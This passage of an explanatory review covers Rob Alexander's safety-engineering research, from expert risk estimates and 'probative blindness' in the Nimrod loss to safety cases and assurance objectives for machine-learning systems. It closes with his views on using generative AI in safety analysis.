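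Rae and colleagues checked the model against nine published peer reviews of risk assessments, covering subjects from nuclear reactors to gluten in food. All but two of the flaws it lists appeared in at least one review, and Rae and colleagues had seen the other two themselves. This is good evidence that the flaws are real. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the team added a flaw whenever a source reported a new one, and peer reviewers may consistently miss some kinds.

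They call the model a hypothesis, and nobody has yet tested its most important claim, that teams producing Level Four assessments agree more closely than teams producing Level Two assessments. A test could build on the benchmark exercises by giving several teams the same plant to assess, grading their reports, and checking whether the estimates in higher-graded reports are closer together.

### Whether experts know better

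When engineers lack failure data, they ask experts to estimate the risk. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed research from psychology, economics and forecasting to find out whether such estimates deserve extra weight for major accidents, which are too rare for past statistics to help much.

They compare estimating a risk to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. If the jar holds 250, a guess of 240 is more accurate than one of 230. Someone who answers "between 240 and 260" is more certain than someone who answers "between 200 and 300". An estimator is well calibrated if the ranges they give with 90% confidence contain the true number 90% of the time. A narrow range is useful only if the estimator is well calibrated, and experts are typically overconfident.

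Research comparing how experts and lay people judge risk is weaker than its influence suggests. In well-known studies, Paul Slovic and colleagues concluded that experts judge risk by likelihood and consequence, while qualitative features distort lay people's judgement. Critics later pointed out that the people classed as experts included a geographer and a lawyer, and that age, gender and education could explain the differences between the groups. Gene Rowe and George Wright found similar problems in eight other studies. None of the eight measured accuracy, so they could show only that the two groups' answers differed.

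In one experiment, insurance underwriters estimated mortality risks only slightly better than lay people, although they saw data on these risks at work. Even this advantage disappears when nobody yet knows the answer. In such cases, experts tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. Rae and Alexander blame a lack of feedback. An engineer who predicts one accident in a million years never learns whether the prediction was right, unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained.

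They make an exception for well-understood physical mechanisms. A structural engineer, for example, can work out whether a bridge will hold a given load. Understanding the mechanism helps most when a few laws from one field govern the outcome, as when predicting how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will change the global temperature, but not how governments will respond. Paté-Cornell would also limit experts to the parts of an analysis where they have real experience, so the two sides disagree less on this point than their titles suggest.

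The evidence for pooling opinions is much better. Suppose a jar holds 250 marbles. If two people guess 200 and 280, their errors are 50 and 30, but the average of their guesses, 240, is off by only 10. If they guess 200 and 230, both too low, the average of 215 is off by 35, which is no worse on average than picking one of the guesses at random. Robert Clemen reviewed experiments on combining forecasts and found that combining always improved them, and that a simple average was often the best method.

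More elaborate ways of combining opinions have no such record. Over thirty papers on maritime accidents alone put expert opinions into Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. None of them shows that this improves accuracy, though most claim it improves objectivity.

For rare accidents, a "simple average" of experts' estimates could mean averaging the probabilities or averaging their exponents. If one expert says 10⁻³ and another says 10⁻⁶, averaging the probabilities gives about 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the lower estimate has almost no effect. Averaging the exponents gives about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 16 times lower. Most of the evidence for averaging comes from estimates of quantities such as the weight of an ox, where the choice of method matters far less.

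Structured elicitation, a set procedure for questioning experts, can remove some known biases. Asking for upper and lower bounds before a best estimate makes people less likely to stick to their first number. Practice questions with feedback reduce overconfidence. Group discussion may also help if members share information and listen to minority views, though groups can settle on the most confident member's answer. Splitting a problem into smaller questions has mixed results, because the split can be wrong.

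The best-known procedure, Roger Cooke's Classical Model, tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. It has been applied to nuclear safety and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, according to a 2019 document from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Critics object that the test questions reward skill with probabilities, which may not carry over to the real question. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration fails to carry over. Rae and Alexander found this dispute still unresolved after 25 years.

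The highlights published with the paper state that methods of combining expert estimates "do not improve validity". The paper itself is more careful. It finds that simple averaging almost always helps, while complicated methods add cost and look rigorous with no demonstrated gain in accuracy. Rae and Alexander want experts to describe what could go wrong and how strong the evidence is, instead of supplying a number that others treat as a measurement. Regulators who set numerical risk targets would find that hard to accept.

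### Probative blindness

An elaborate procedure that makes people more confident without making the estimate more accurate is an example of what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness ("probative" means tending to prove something). The safety engineer Peter Bishop summarised McDermid's 2014 keynote on the idea as being "about people ignoring or not seeking contrary evidence". He suggested that it might apply to the Boeing 787 battery fire at Boston Logan (Bishop, 2014, *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*). *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) defines the term more broadly, as a safety activity providing unwarranted assurance and failing to change people's beliefs about safety when it should.

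Suppose a manager is 90% sure that an aircraft is safe and commissions an analysis that approves 95% of safe aircraft. If the analysis also approves 90% of unsafe aircraft, its approval should raise the manager's confidence only to 90.5%. If it approves 10% of unsafe aircraft, its approval should raise that confidence to 98.8%. The reports might look identical in both cases, and a manager who doesn't know how often the analysis approves unsafe aircraft can't tell how much confidence its approval should add.

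In probative blindness, everyone may follow the procedure correctly and sincerely believe the result, although the procedure had little chance of revealing a danger. It requires neither an ordinary error, such as entering the wrong failure rate, which a colleague may catch, nor dishonesty, such as hiding a known danger.

The loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 fits this description. The aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The judge who led the official review attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe, a danger that dated back to design flaws some 30 years earlier (Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). Rae, Alexander and McDermid cite the review in their 2014 paper when criticising analysts who report their conclusions separately from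 their analysis.

In 2004 and 2005 the military outsourced a safety case for the Nimrod, which produced a great deal of paper and declared the aircraft safe. Haddon-Cave's *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) says it missed obvious risks. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the consultancy Risktec's summary of the Nimrod review, explains that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise.

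Overlooking the pipe was an error, but the deeper problem was that people had decided the answer before the search began, so the search was unlikely to change their minds. The finished document then gave them another reason to believe that answer, and all of this could happen without bad faith.

An accident like this proves that a safety activity can falsely reassure people, but not how often that happens or whether the false assurance caused the accident. Researchers would also need to examine safety cases for aircraft that never crashed, some of which may have been just as complacent. Accident cases also leave out successes, because when an analysis persuades people to move the pipe, there is no fire for a public inquiry to investigate.

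### Studying safety work as people do it

In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020), Alexander and his co-authors call accidents the most interesting and least useful things to study. Researchers almost always see an accident through evidence that investigators have already selected and interpreted, and nobody can tell what made an accident unusual by studying only that accident. Alexander and his co-authors urge researchers to study work, including the ordinary work of safety engineers.

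The manifesto argues that safety science has stagnated. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, it counts a line of research as progressing only if new versions of a theory make new predictions and some of these come true. By this standard, STAMP, the accident model behind System Theoretic Process Analysis, has made no theoretical progress since Nancy Leveson introduced it in 2004, despite many published case studies. The manifesto makes similar complaints about risk assessment, safety cases and surveys of "safety climate". Alexander and his co-authors acknowledge that these are personal opinions backed by examples, and they include themselves in the criticism.

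The manifesto contains seven commitments. Researchers should study work instead of accidents, describe current practice before prescribing changes, theorise before measuring, directly observe the practices they study, place each study within a suitable discipline, prefer real case studies to worked examples, and treat practitioners as respected partners. Several of Alexander's earlier papers would not meet all of these commitments, including the 2008 chapter, whose analysis of artificial platelets was a worked example. He followed the manifesto with *Exemplar Papers for Reality-Based Safety Engineering* (2023). Osborne and colleagues (2024) have since compared safety practice as desired, as required and as observed.

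The 2014 paper on QRA had already suggested a study of this kind, in which researchers could go through the hazard logs of real projects to see when engineers found each hazard and how much their risk estimates changed as the design developed. Estimates that never changed, whatever the engineers found, would be a sign of probative blindness, which researchers could detect before anyone was hurt.

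## Safety cases, machine learning and his programme and committee work

In conventional software development, engineers write down what the system must do, break that into smaller requirements, write code for each one and test the code against it. A safety assessor can then trace a line of code to the requirement it serves. Machine learning breaks this link, because developers supply examples and a training algorithm finds behaviour that fits them.

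Suppose a delivery robot has to recognise pedestrians. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so the developer collects labelled photographs, and these become the specification. If none of them shows a person in a wheelchair, the robot may never learn to stop for one, and no written requirement will reveal the gap. The trained network is also hard to inspect, because it may consist of millions of numbers and an engineer can't point to the ones that make the robot stop.

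Alexander's work on this subject consists mainly of position papers, guidance and opinion, so it offers reasoned judgement instead of experimental results.

### A medical scanner and three horizons

In *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018) sorted the problems by how close engineers were to solving them. They wrote on behalf of a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers. The paper sets out the group's position more than it surveys the literature.

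Their running example is an imaginary system in which a neural network reads a patient's scan and gives one of three answers: take another image, start a treatment with unpleasant side effects, or give the all-clear. The network stops learning before it is used, so the same image always gets the same answer. Even this simple system has no safe default, because asking for another image worries a healthy patient and delays treatment for a sick one. Alexander and his co-authors say that if engineers cannot show that this system is safe, they may have little chance of doing so for driverless cars.

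| How close to a solution | Examples | Who should work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Quite close | Noticing that scans no longer resemble the training data; making sure an "advisory" system only advises | Developers and regulators, on real products |
| Unclear | Deciding how independent the test data must be; listing the typical errors of machine learning; handing control of a car back to its driver | Applied researchers |
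| Possibly unsolvable | Systems that keep learning in use; interactions between different makers' driverless cars; threats nobody has thought of | Basic researchers |

Even the first row is difficult. A system is only advisory if the doctor can independently check its advice. The hospital must also be willing to investigate a bad outcome without automatically blaming a doctor who overruled the machine. Alexander and his co-authors thought that solving the problems in this row alone would probably not be enough to safely deploy "anything of note".

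They also listed solutions that do not work, such as putting driverless cars on the road and waiting for the safe miles to add up. Demonstrating a rate below one death per 100 million miles with 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without a death. Alexander and colleagues object that any change to the car would invalidate all the evidence, because nobody can relate particular miles to particular parts of the design. This is too strong for a change such as a new door lock, which would hardly matter, but it is nearly right for machine learning, because retraining a network can alter its behaviour anywhere. Many of the miles would also be uneventful and reveal little about emergencies.

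Another proposal is to test a machine the way we test a learner driver or a guide dog. Such tests work because people and animals apply their training to new situations in familiar ways. Neural networks do not. Researchers have shown that small changes to an image, which would not fool a person, can completely change a network's answer. Explanations of individual decisions help accident investigators, but nobody could read enough of them to judge the system's overall behaviour.

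UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, appeared in 2020. Wagner and Carlan (2024) report in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that safety cases have since become best practice for autonomous vehicles. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as filling a gap left by older car standards, which do not go far enough for highly automated driving.

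The technology has changed more than the standards have. The imaginary scanner did one job and had three possible answers, whereas a general-purpose language model can produce almost any text for almost any purpose. This makes it much harder to state the use and setting that a safety case must cover. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) "nascent".

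### The working group and its objectives

Alexander (2018) wrote the working group's terms of reference, *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group*. They opened membership to anyone interested and planned three or four meetings a year, with new guidance annually. The group would stop when it was no longer needed, most likely because formal standards had caught up. It avoided defining "autonomous" because earlier initiatives had failed by becoming too complex or too vague, and it left ordinary safety engineering to existing standards.

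The resulting guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, has had four versions. The first (Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019) dealt only with individual learned components. The second (2020) added the systems around them, and the third (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2022) drew on experience from several projects. The fourth (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2024) keeps the focus on machine learning.

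The guidance has three levels. In a medical diagnosis system, for example, the computation level covers the network that classifies an image as benign or malignant. The architecture level covers the protection around it, such as checks on the image or a second classifier. The platform level covers what the whole application should and should not do. Each level divides into viewpoints called projections. The computation level has five: experience (the training data), task (the required performance), algorithm, software and hardware. Each projection has numbered objectives, with suggestions for meeting them. Developers can organise their work differently, but the group expects them to provide evidence for each objective or justify treating it lightly.

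Under objective COM1-4, for example, a developer must protect against harm from distribution shift, which happens when the inputs in use differ from those in training. For the scanner, the underlying requirement is that its diagnoses stay correct as the hospital changes. The 2018 paper distinguishes three kinds of shift:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, for instance because a new scanner produces brighter images.
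- **Prior probability shift:** the mix of correct answers changes, for instance because the hospital starts screening healthy people and fewer patients are ill.
- **Concept shift:** the right answer for a given input changes, for instance because doctors revise their view of who benefits from treatment.

Software can detect the brighter images by comparing recent scans with the training data. It may also detect the change in patients from the proportions of each diagnosis. But if only the right answer has changed, the scans and the network's answers will look the same. The hospital would then have to follow up its patients, for example by recording how many return with symptoms after an all-clear, as the 2018 paper suggests.

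The developer must also decide how sensitive the check should be. In a hospital that takes 500 scans a day, a check that wrongly flags 1% of normal scans will raise five false alarms daily. A less sensitive check would raise fewer but miss more real changes. The response to an alarm is handled at the architecture level, where objective ARC1-2 requires the system to tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training. The system could, for example, send the scan to a radiologist. Evidence for the safety case could include tests with scans from an unfamiliar machine, reasons for the chosen sensitivity, and a demonstration that flagged scans reach the radiologist.

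The group's view of this problem changed. In 2018, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks wrote that data in use should be "statistically indistinguishable" from the development data. By 2022, the guidance warned against comparing the two too rigidly. Developers often add extra examples of rare but important cases to the training data, so a good training set won't match an ordinary day's scans. Two sets of data can also match statistically but differ in meaning. For example, if values are spread symmetrically around zero, reversing every sign leaves their distribution unchanged. The group had listed this problem as close to being solved, but four years later it still left the choice of test to the developer.

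In the 2022 guidance, the group said its objectives had a stronger basis in theory than in practice, and it did not yet consider them "proven through use". Experience on projects had led it to clarify one objective and drop another as unnecessary. It had also compared the objectives with other guidance, including UL 4600 and the body of knowledge from York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which Lloyd's Register Foundation backs.

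This agreement shows that informed people from different industries think these are the right questions. That is useful to a developer who might otherwise overlook distribution shift, and to a regulator deciding what to ask. The agreement doesn't show that systems meeting the objectives have fewer accidents, and specialists who read the same research may share the same blind spots. The comparisons are also not all independent. The University of Sheffield's *Dr Rob Alexander*, an undated biography, lists him as both chair of the working group and a member of AAIP's technical management team.

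A 2025 newsletter from the Safety-Critical Systems Club lists Philippa Ryan as the contact for Alexander's former group. It also describes a successor, the Safe AI Working Group, which started under Alan Simpson at the club's 2024 symposium. Simpson was scheduled to present it again in February 2026. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), which succeeded AAIP, published an article by Alexander in 2026 that does not mention him holding a post there. Neither the biography nor the article mentions service on the committees of SafeAI, AISafety or WAISE, three workshops on AI safety.

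### Whether safety cases work

The objectives help developers write safety cases, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, found very little serious research on whether safety cases make systems safer. (This is Richard Hawkins, not the Heather Hawkins who co-wrote the 2015 report on situation coverage.) Safety cases go back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and researchers have since produced notations, software tools and mathematical versions. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes", and the main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews with people describing their own work.

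Critics had meanwhile objected, plausibly, that safety cases cost money that could pay for other safety work, and that an engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins feared a "crisis of legitimacy" if the field could not answer such doubts. They gave good reasons why a crisis might come, but no sign that one had begun. Safety cases have since spread to autonomous vehicles, which suggests that there has been no such crisis, but their wider use is not evidence that they work.

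Their main remedy is to study how a safety case has its effect. Accidents are too rare to be a practical measure in most studies, but if safety cases work, it must be through intermediate steps that researchers can observe. An engineer writing the argument might find a contradiction and tell a designer, who then changes the braking system. Researchers can check whether each step happens and what stops it. Perhaps, for example, designers listen only when the person who found the contradiction has enough status.

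Habli and colleagues also want researchers to compare rival theories instead of testing whether safety cases have any effect. Safety cases almost certainly have some effect, if only by taking money from other work. One theory might be that writing the argument exposes gaps in the design, and a rival might be that it reinforces the team's existing beliefs. The second would produce the false assurance that Rae and Alexander call probative blindness.

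The 2021 paper outlines a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and the documents required by the DO-178C standard. Researchers would first use interviews, surveys and observation to see whether engineers better understood and controlled the software's contribution to hazards. They would then count software-related safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument would make little difference to familiar wheel-braking software but would reduce safety events in software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously.

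They did not run this study, which they acknowledge would be expensive and might not attract industry funding. They consider observational case studies more practical. The paper mentions machine learning only in passing, but its suggestion about the unmanned aircraft matters most for learned systems. If the suggestion is right, safety cases are most valuable where the technology is new, which is where developers have been adopting them, but experience with familiar systems is not enough to assume that it is right.

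In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) has since proposed a method to address several of the same weaknesses, including confirmation bias and safety cases that engineers write retrospectively as paperwork. He thinks a better process will help more than new notations or tools, and wants teams to look for ways their system may be unsafe. The 2021 paper suggests judging such a method by watching whether teams that use it change their designs as a result.

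In 2021, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins warned about automation, suggesting that the manual work in a safety case, which researchers often treat as a weakness, may be valuable because it makes engineers understand their system better. They raised this as a possibility for researchers to investigate. Five years later, Alexander made a stronger version of the idea central to his advice on generative AI.

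### Generative AI in safety work

Alexander (2026) begins *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* by saying that nobody knows what generative AI will do for us or to us, and that it is "foolish or dishonest" to talk in certainties. People still have to decide whether to use it, so he recommends matching the effort to the risk. The article covers the risks of particular uses and takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI.

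A model needs little oversight when it makes a picture in place of stock art, but much more when it summarises medical results or decides who gets credit. In those cases, the organisation has to foresee likely failures, work out their consequences, take steps to prevent or catch them, and monitor what happens in use. Alexander compares this to building custom software rather than using a bought program. He warns that a use that seemed to work well as a prototype may not be viable.

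This is ordinary safety engineering, and it suits a technology whose failures are hard to predict. However, the article does not discuss a limit of monitoring, which is that sampling finds common errors quickly but rare ones slowly. Suppose a hospital's model writes 2,000 summaries a week and one in a thousand omits a serious finding. If a doctor checks 100 summaries each week, the weekly chance of seeing such an omission is about 10%. After ten weeks, about 20 patients will have had a faulty summary, and the chance that the doctor has seen at least one is still only about 63%. The organisation therefore has to prevent rare but severe errors by other means.

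Alexander is most cautious about letting generative AI control safety-critical behaviour directly, for example by choosing treatment actions or turning spoken instructions into a car's movements. He says engineers would have almost none of the guarantees they rely on in safety-critical software. He doesn't rule out such uses, but says the road to them "will be, and should be, long", and wants laboratory research, standards shared across industries and specialised methods of safety analysis first.

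His most distinctive argument is about using generative AI for the safety analysis itself. He says the value of the analysis is in what engineers learn while making hazard lists and fault trees. The lists and trees themselves "are not the point", and the total probability at the top of a fault tree is often deeply questionable anyway. He concludes that nobody can judge from the result alone how well the analysis went.

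For example, a team that draws the fault tree for the delivery robot's brakes by hand may notice the shared battery and add a second one. If a model draws the tree and leaves out the battery, the tree may look just as complete. The engineers who receive it may know less about the robot than a team that had to work out how it brakes.

The claim that a hazard list alone cannot show whether it is complete is sound, but it applies equally to lists made by people. A model is easier to test than a team of engineers, because researchers can run it repeatedly on many systems whose hazards are already known and count how many it finds. Its output for one robot cannot show that it did well, but its record across a hundred robots could give some grounds for trusting it.

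The claim that engineers lose insight is harder to assess, and Alexander offers no data for it. If the model's tree includes the battery, engineers can learn about the battery by reading the tree. They might learn more by challenging a model's draft than by starting from scratch, but they might also skim the draft and sign it.

Other safety engineers are already trying out such tools. Fulford, Wilkinson, Wylie and Hankins, from the engineering firm BMT, were due to present *AI-assisted HAZOP* at the Safety-Critical Systems Club's symposium in February 2026. In the subtitle, they ask whether prompt engineering, the careful wording of instructions to a model, can "deliver a credible HAZOP assessment". A credible assessment would matter to a company that has to produce one, and engineers could compare it with an experienced team's work. But it would not resolve Alexander's concern, because he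 thinks a convincing document is little evidence of what anyone learned.

His objection is weaker when engineers can test the output. If a simulated drone crashes in an edge case from the University of York's scenario generator, engineers can investigate the crash even if they don't understand how the language model produced the scenario. But they still cannot tell which dangerous scenarios the model missed.

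An experiment could test the claim about insight. Two groups of engineers would analyse the same robot, one by hand and one with a model's help. The researchers would then take the documents away, change the design (for example, by powering both brakes from one battery) and see which group noticed the new hazard.
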